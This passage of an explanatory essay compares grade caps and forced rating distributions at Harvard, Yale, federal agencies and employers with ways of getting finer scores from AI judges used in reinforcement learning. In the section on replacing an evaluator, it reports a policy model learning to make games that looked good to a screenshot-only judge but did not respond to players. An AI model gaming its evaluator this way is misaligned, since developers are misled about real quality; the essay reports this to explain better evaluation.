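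The cap will reduce the number of A's, but whether an A becomes more informative depends on how hard the coursework is. Harvard's *“A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies” Key Points for Deliberation* (2026) says that a student who averages 97% in a course should not get an A-minus, and that the line between the two grades should not fall between nearly perfect performances. It asks instructors to make courses hard enough to separate the strongest students. Without harder coursework, an instructor would have to decide the last few A's on differences of a point or less.

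### The allowance for small classes

The extra four A's make the cap much looser in small classes. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, objected to this before the vote. Schwartz (2026), in *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment*, proposed a different formula:

maximum number of A's = 0.2N + 0.6√N, rounded up

N is the number of undergraduates in the class. The table compares the two rules:

| Students | A's under Harvard's rule | A's under Schwartz's rule |
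|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 7 (35%) |
| 50 | 14 (28%) | 15 (30%) |
| 100 | 24 (24%) | 26 (26%) |
| 150 | 34 (23%) | 38 (25%) |

Schwartz's formula assumes that an A should go to the top 20% of students, who are spread across classes at random. A class of N has 0.2N such students on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4√N. A strict 20% limit would be too low for about 25% to 35% of classes with up to 20 students. To cover 95% of classes, the limit must be 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which adds 0.66√N to the 0.2N. Schwartz lowers this addition to 0.6√N because the normal approximation is too generous for small classes.

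Harvard's rule allows five A's in any seminar of five students. Under these assumptions, all five would deserve an A in only about one in 3,000 such seminars, and none would in a third of them.

Schwartz also estimated the effect on the grades that Harvard gave in 2024–25, assuming that every instructor gives as many A's as possible:

| Classes | Actual share of A's | Harvard's rule | Schwartz's rule |
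|---|---|---|---|
| 12 students or fewer | 77% | 71% | 51% |
| More than 12 students | 61% | 27% | 28% |
| All | 63% | 32% | 31% |

The two rules would reduce A's by nearly the same amount overall, since the small classes account for only about 13% of enrolments. But Schwartz argues that graduate schools look most closely at small, advanced classes. If 71% of students in these classes get A's, an A will be weak evidence that a student is exceptional in the subject.

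The disagreement is largely about the comparison group. If an A means being in the top fifth of all Harvard students, most students in an advanced seminar might deserve A's, because the seminar attracts strong students. Schwartz replies that nearly every student takes advanced classes in some subject, so an A there should mean being exceptional among advanced students. Past grading supports a smaller allowance. When Schwartz fitted a percentage of the class plus a constant number of A's to earlier grades, the constant stayed between 1 and 2, while the percentage rose from about 20% in 2003 to 60%.

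The subcommittee expects percentile rank to discourage students from choosing small classes just to get an A. If all five students in a seminar get an A, each is at the 50th percentile, while in a course of 100 that gives the maximum of 24 As, each student with an A is at the 88th. But percentile rank will matter only for honours within Harvard, because transcripts won't show it and employers will see the same A for both courses.

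### Orchestras and other selected groups

The Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra resembles the example of equally good essays. It has more than 100 members, all chosen by audition. Its conductor, Federico Cortese, told The Harvard Crimson that ranking them against each other felt uncomfortable (*As the Grade Cap Looms*, 2026). If 100 students enrolled for credit, the cap would allow 24 A's. Cortese would accept a satisfactory/unsatisfactory scale if all performance courses used it.

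In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the newspaper's editorial board makes a similar argument about Math 55, a demanding course for students with unusual preparation. It says that Harvard has confused a common grading standard with a common grading distribution. Students selected for such a course may still differ a lot, even though selection makes them more alike. A hard mathematics exam can separate very able students more easily than a conductor can separate the members of a violin section.

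Theatre courses have the opposite problem, because beginners and experienced performers may be in the same class. Last year 91% of undergraduates in Theatre, Dance and Media courses got an A. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre there, now gives more weight to weekly writing assignments, attendance and punctuality. These are easier to grade consistently, but Simpson worries about students who meet all these requirements without being very creative, and about gifted performers who don't meet them.

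In that case the grades could become more spread out and more reliable but measure acting less well. An instructor under pressure to find differences will tend to use the ones that are easiest to defend.

### Yale's proposals

In spring 2026, a Yale faculty committee recommended a stricter approach, limiting average course grades to a B and adding more context to transcripts, according to GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026). Sarath Sanga, a law professor on the committee, said current grades were "essentially only identifying the bottom end of the class".

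A B average is 3.0, far below what Harvard's cap would produce. Schwartz estimates that reducing A's to 20% would lower Harvard's average only from 3.77 to 3.66, because the students who lost an A could all get an A-minus. To reach 3.0, instructors would have to use the lower grades again. A limit on the average would also bring back the problem Wellesley had, where instructors lowered some grades to offset higher ones.

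Yale was also considering a cap on A's by November 2026. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026) describes the cap as a proposal, not an adopted rule.

### Forced distributions at work

Some employers use a forced distribution to identify the weakest employees and dismiss them. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated this policy in *Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential*. They found that it could noticeably improve a workforce, but most of the gain came in the first several years. The gain depended mainly on how many people the company dismissed and how many left by choice.

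An invented example shows why the gains shrink. A company dismisses the lowest-rated 10% of its staff each year and replaces them with average applicants. Staff and applicants start with the same normal distribution of ability, ratings are perfect, and nobody else leaves.

| Year | Rise in average ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

As the weakest people leave, the next 10% are closer to the average applicant, so replacing them achieves less. The gains would be even smaller with real ratings. With a reliability of 0.25, about what the studies of managers found for a single rater, the first year's gain would be 0.09.

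Forced distributions can also change how hard people work. In *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013), Berger, Harbring and Sliwka ran an experiment in which supervisors' ratings determined workers' bonuses. Some supervisors could give any ratings, while others had to give their workers different grades. Workers under the forced distribution produced about 6% to 12% more. The benefit was less clear when workers had already experienced unrestricted ratings.

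When the researchers gave workers an easy way to sabotage each other, the forced distribution reduced performance instead. Under a quota, people benefit when a colleague does badly, so the quota's effect on output depends on how much they can help or hinder each other.

Harvard's students face the same incentive when they study together. Harvard notes that few students believe they would sabotage a classmate for an A, but people may not predict or admit it, and refusing to share notes is much easier than sabotage. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, accepts that it will discourage collaboration in some courses but calls that "a price worth paying".

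### The new federal limits

Until recently, US regulations prohibited agencies from using forced distributions for employee ratings. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed the ban in two steps.

The federal limits on top ratings began with senior executives. Kupor (2025), director of the US Office of Personnel Management, announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* that from the 2026 fiscal year, agencies with at least five career senior executives could give no more than 30% of them one of the top two ratings. About 96% had received one of those ratings in 2023. The President can waive the limit for outstanding performance.

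This rule makes no allowance for small groups. An agency with five executives can give only one of them a high rating, since two would be 40%. Suppose 30% of all executives deserve a high rating and are spread across agencies at random. Even if every manager judged perfectly, about 45% of the deserving executives would miss out in agencies with five executives, compared with about 6% in agencies with 100.

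The rules for most other federal employees changed on August 6, 2026. Kupor (2026), in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, says the new rules let OPM require a standard distribution of ratings across agencies. They also prevent employees from challenging a rating through grievance procedures, which removes one way to correct a mistake.

FEDmanager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that OPM first published example targets of about 10% of employees (range 5% to 15%) for the top rating and about 20% (range 15% to 25%) for the next one. The targets could vary by occupation, location and part of an agency. In September, OPM set the looser 40% cap on high ratings.

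The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, objects that managers will rate people against each other instead of on their ability and skill. The objection is strongest for small teams whose members all do well. Flexible ranges reduce this problem, but they also let managers argue that their team is the exception.

### Quotas for AI judges

Quotas are most useful for people who inflate scores to avoid losing students or disappointing a colleague. An AI judge has no such motive, but a quota can still help if the judge detects differences that its scores don't show.

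The best evidence comes from an experiment on breaking ties. When GPT-5 had given two responses the same score and then compared them side by side, it usually picked the better one. The experiment used only pairs in which one response was better, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge must choose between equally good responses.

Training can also discourage ties. It did so for the smaller J1 judge, but the judge became hardly more accurate on the pairs it did not tie. Rank-based training rewards already impose a strict forced distribution. In *ArenaRL*'s knockout tournament, the winner always gets the full reward, whether all the responses are excellent or all are poor.

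A developer could also limit how many responses in a batch may get the top score. None of the AI experiments described so far tested this. Suppose a judge can give the top score to only 4 of 16 responses. Those four earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so GRPO would give the four an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all 16 were equally good, the policy model would still get a full-sized update, in a direction set by chance. Without the limit, all 16 would get the same score and the model would not change.

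The judge would also need to see the whole batch, because a program that applies a quota after the judge has scored the items can't break ties. For example, the untrained judge gave 573 of 600 plans the top score. If a program allowed only 120 top scores, it would have to choose them at random from the 573.

Another untested possibility is to penalise a judge for using its scale unevenly. A judge could avoid the penalty by giving each score equally often, which it could do by scoring at random or by length. The penalty would also push it to give different scores to items of equal quality.

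A developer could test either method on pairs of responses, some with a known better response and some with two equally good ones. If the method recovers information hidden by the ties, the judge should pick the better response well over half the time on the unequal pairs it used to tie. The equal pairs would show how often the judge now produces a false difference.

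## Getting finer scores without a quota

A quota makes a judge separate pieces of work even when it can't tell them apart. Other remedies are meant to make the scores more informative. Which one helps depends on whether the standard is vague, rounding hides differences, scores mean different things for different prompts, or work of differing quality already gets the top score.

### Describing each score level

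If a scale runs from 0 to 5 and nothing describes a 4, the judge has to guess where good work ends and excellent work begins. Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CogEvol* while training models to turn a course outline into slides and interactive web pages. Their judge scored the web pages on six qualities, and most of its scores were near the top, so they rewrote its instructions to describe work at each level.

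They compared the old and new instructions on 500 pages from each of two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The table shows the share of pages that got a 4 or a 5.

| Quality | Smaller model, before → after | Larger model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 21% → 4% | 59% → 29% |
| Readability | 73% → 28% | 84% → 41% |
| Aesthetics | 67% → 6% | 92% → 47% |
| Following instructions | 40% → 4% | 94% → 52% |
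| Teaching value | 30% → 4% | 89% → 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 75% → 11% | 97% → 65% |

For scientific correctness, the share of the larger model's pages with a full 5 fell from 91% to 3% under the new instructions. Many of those pages moved down just one level, since 62% now got a 4. Even so, at least 83% of pairs must have tied under the old instructions, while ties at 4 make up only about 38% of pairs under the new ones.

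Lower scores could just mean a stricter judge, so agreement with people is a better test. On 128 pages with human ratings, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones rose from 0.67 to 0.74. A second judge model improved less, from 0.69 to 0.72.

The new instructions seem to have helped most where the old scores were most crowded. The smaller model's old scores had been highest for scientific correctness, readability and aesthetics. The gap between the two models' average scores widened on those three qualities, from 0.68 to 1.17 points for scientific correctness, and narrowed slightly on the other three.

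Tu and colleagues used agreement with human ratings both to choose between versions of the instructions and to evaluate the final version, which may make it look better than it is. The 128 pages came from two models of very different ability, so part of the correlation may come from the judge telling the models apart. But GRPO needs a judge that can separate one model's responses to the same prompt. The company keeps the instructions confidential and reports no training run that changed only the score descriptions.

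A vague task can cause the same trouble as a vague scale. When the requests for slides gave only a topic, the judge's content scores were too noisy for the model to learn much from. Detailed requests gave the judge something to check, and the slides' content improved.

### Described levels for human raters

Employers do the same with behaviourally anchored rating scales, which describe what an employee does at each level. A 4 for customer service might mean that the employee resolves most complaints on the day they arrive. Employers can also train managers by having them rate the same examples and discuss where their ratings differ.

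Both methods aim to reduce the influence of each manager's own habits, but neither gives managers a reason to rate honestly. Those habits accounted for more than half of the variation in the studies of managers' ratings. The supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's typing experiment had an unusually clear standard, yet they still inflated ratings that decided pay.

Descriptions also need to refer to something raters can check. In *DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three professionals rated each piece of AI-made short drama, using a written description for each of five levels. One rater's scores correlated at 0.44 with the average of the other raters' scores on whether a storyboard kept the script's dialogue, but at only 0.04 on its audiovisual style. The researchers dropped three other qualities from the benchmark because the raters barely agreed on them.

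An AI judge can't reliably learn a standard that people don't share. If its scores bunch together on a quality that people judge by different standards, rewriting the criterion is more useful than adding levels to the scale.

### Recovering what rounding hides

Sometimes the standard is clear enough but the final score hides the judge's doubts. Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, described earlier, showed that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can separate many tied pairs correctly. This average is the expected score:

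expected score = Σ (score × probability of that score)

Suppose a judge gives one essay a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 5. The essay's expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. A second essay with a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 5 has an expected score of 4.1. If the judge reports only the most likely score for each essay, both get a 4.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combine expected scores with a longer scale:

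1. The judge scores a response on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one.
2. A program reads the probability of each valid score and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. It calculates the expected score and converts it back to the original scale.

A test on 10,800 pairs of responses measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own verdict when it compared the same two responses side by side. The middle columns of the table appear to show the effect of each change alone.

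| Judge | Ordinary five-point score | Expected score, five points | Ordinary score, 100 points | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Part of this improvement comes from how Wang and colleagues define a conflict. They count two equal scores as a conflict whenever the side-by-side comparison produces a winner, so breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts.

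The gains in accuracy are less impressive. On the five-point scale, the new score was closer than the ordinary one to a human-checked score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. On the 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 56%.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose preferred responses for training two policy models. Using the finer scores instead of ordinary five-point scores raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen model. With 805 test questions, gains this small could be partly luck.

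A judge can also learn to give expected scores. Shi and colleagues trained judges to predict average human ratings this way, using five described levels. When these judges ranked systems that generate still images, the correlation with human scores was 0.955, compared with 0.937 for the team's best judge that relied on instructions and software tools. For video, the correlations were 0.851 and 0.800. The trained judges had also learned from human ratings, so expected scores may account for only part of the gain.

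Expected scores can't separate responses if the judge puts all its probability on 4 for every one. They can also hide how spread out the probabilities are, because an even split between 3 and 5 averages 4, the same as putting all the probability on 4. Developers also need access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Averaging many separate scores, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with J1, doesn't require that access but takes more computing.

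Random noise can break ties with much less effort, but it recovers no information about differences in quality. When training on slides, Tu and colleagues add random noise of up to ±0.03 to the advantages, so a group with identical scores still changes the policy model, but in an arbitrary direction.

### Why more points need not mean more information

A longer scale has room for more differences, but the judge has to be able to see them. Suppose quality and error are both normally distributed and a judge has a reliability of 0.8. Even with unlimited steps, its scores can't carry more information about quality than this:

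maximum mutual information = −½ log₂(1 − reliability)

This gives 1.16 bits. The table shows how close the judge gets with scales of different lengths if it uses each score equally often.

| Scale | Score entropy | Mutual information with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.32 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 10 points | 3.32 bits | 1.07 bits |
| 100 points | 6.64 bits | Less than 1.16 bits |

Going from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale adds one bit of score entropy, but only 0.12 bits of that is information about quality, and the rest is noise. With a reliability of 0.5, no scale could carry more than 0.5 bits of information about quality.

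Gondara and colleagues found that real judges also leave most of a long scale unused when scoring from 0 to 100. Scores can be unstable even on a short scale. Tu and colleagues had their judge score 500 pages three times each on a scale from 0 to 5, and its three scores for scientific correctness matched on only 56% of pages.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found fewer conflicts on a 100-point scale than on a 5-point one. Expected scores had fewer conflicts than ordinary scores on all three scales tested (5, 10 and 100 points).

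In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales, then compared the average human and AI scores. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by the 0–100 scale (0.840) and the 0–10 scale (0.805).

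This doesn't show that fewer steps are better, because people and models could give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the short one. If the number of steps explained the results, the 0 to 10 scale should have come between the other two, but it came last. The numbers on the scale may instead have affected how strictly people or models scored.

The best scale also varied by task. The 0 to 5 scale gave the best agreement on four of the six sets of items. The 0 to 100 scale was best for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, and the 0 to 10 scale was best for open-ended answers. Each set had only 25 items, so these differences are uncertain.

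The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues' measure falls if a model scores everything a point too high, even if it ranks every item correctly. Wang and colleagues mainly tested the order of scores, which matters more for GRPO. A developer could test a few scales on pairs of responses where the better one is known, then keep the shortest scale that separates better from worse about as well as the others.

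### Scores that mean the same for every prompt

Calibration turns a judge's scores into probabilities that match how often the judge is right. This can make the scores comparable across prompts, which ordinary reward-model scores are not.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built a calibrated reward for mathematics:

1. A 26-billion-parameter model reads a problem and an answer, and gives a probability that the answer is correct. It doesn't write any reasoning or see the official answer.
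2. It does this twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and a program averages the results.
3. A formula with two constants, a and b, corrects the average probability p:

reward = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)

They chose the constants using 1,024 answers they knew to be right or wrong, all from other models, and didn't change the constants during training. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, a probability of 0.9 would become 0.77 and 0.6 would become 0.36.

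They used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Dr. GRPO version of the method, which keeps the size of the gaps between rewards. The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge's probabilities, calibrated the same way | 75.5% |
| New model's calibrated probabilities | 76.8% |
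| Official answers | 76.9% |

The new reward worked about as well as the official answers. On the policy model's own responses, the new reward's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. When only one of eight answers was right, the new reward ranked that answer highest 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge.

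Calibration may not explain these results. As long as a is positive, the formula never changes the order of two answers, so it can't make a judge better at ranking them. Both judges went through the same calibration, and no training run used uncalibrated probabilities. The comparison therefore tests how the new model produces probabilities more than it tests calibration. The 1.3-point difference between the two trained policy models could also be due to chance.

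Calibration on one set of problems may not hold on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on 1,758 problems that the policy model usually failed. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On computer code, which the judge couldn't run, only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct. A developer would need new labelled answers whenever the type or difficulty of the work changed much.

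### Making room at the ends of the scale

If nearly all responses deserve the top score, even a perfect judge will give nearly all of them the same score. Harder tasks can restore the differences, but tasks that are too hard cause ties at the bottom. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the eight answers were either all right or all wrong in 57% of groups.

One answer to ties at the bottom is partial credit. For wrong answers to the hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor had their judge estimate where the first mistake occurred and gave a reward of:

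0.5 × share of steps before the first mistake

If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is in step 8, the reward is 0.35. A correct answer still earns 1.

To test whether the judge had found real mistakes, researchers had the original policy model restart 800 failed solutions. The model reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step the judge had flagged, but only 6.9% when it had to keep that step. Keeping a step chosen at random made no difference, so the judge's estimates contained real information.

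In training, partial credit gave the policy model something to learn from in the 42% to 51% of groups where every answer was wrong. The model's accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7% with partial credit and 75.3% when only correct answers earned a reward, but this difference is too small to show that partial credit helped.

Task variety matters as well as difficulty. When Tu and colleagues used only slide requests written by one model, the eight slides in each group got similar scores and the advantages shrank towards zero. Within 200 training steps, the policy model was worse than before reinforcement learning. Bringing back requests written by several models fixed the problem.

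Stricter criteria can also separate responses that would otherwise all get top scores. A judge that checks only whether an essay has a clear argument could start checking whether the essay also answers the best objection. This helps if only some of the essays do, and if the developer considers answering objections part of quality.

### Replacing a worn-out evaluator

Finer scores won't help when an evaluator has stopped measuring quality. Tu and colleagues found this with educational games. Their judge saw only screenshots, so the policy model learned to make games that looked good but didn't respond to the player. They added a program that operates each game's controls, and gave a score of zero to games that didn't respond.

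When the same smaller model was trained on the same data, training with the old evaluator lowered its scores for games by 12.1 points out of 100, while training with the new one raised them by 5.8. In small tests by people, 25% of pages from an earlier system were unusable, compared with 10% from the larger model trained with the new evaluator, though the tests did not use exactly the same tasks.

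Replacing an evaluator makes old and new scores hard to compare. An earlier revision of the judge lowered all scores by about 25 points, which could have looked like a sudden loss of quality. Adding 25 points to every new score wouldn't have solved the problem, because revisions can affect some work more than others. The old evaluator recorded a fall of 9.7 points in the larger model's games after training, while the new one recorded a fall of 36 points for the same games.

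Ties make it even harder to convert old scores to new ones. The new instructions spread the larger model's many 5s for scientific correctness over several levels, so nobody could work out a page's new score from its old one. Tu and colleagues therefore rescore every earlier model's pages whenever the evaluator changes.

Changing only the scale can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues converted each AI judge's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured the agreement between the scales. It averaged about 0.96 on moral questions but only 0.74 on open-ended answers.

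A developer who plans to replace an evaluator should save a varied set of responses and have both versions score them. If the difference is the same for every response, subtracting it makes the old and new scores comparable. If it varies, the developer has to rescore the old responses with the new evaluator. GRPO can continue with the new evaluator either way, because it compares only scores from the same group. But a chart that joins the old scores to the new ones without either correction would be misleading.

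Schools face the same difficulty when they change their grading rules. An A given before Harvard's cap will reflect a different standard from one given after it, and the university can't regrade years of essays and exams to make the grades comparable.
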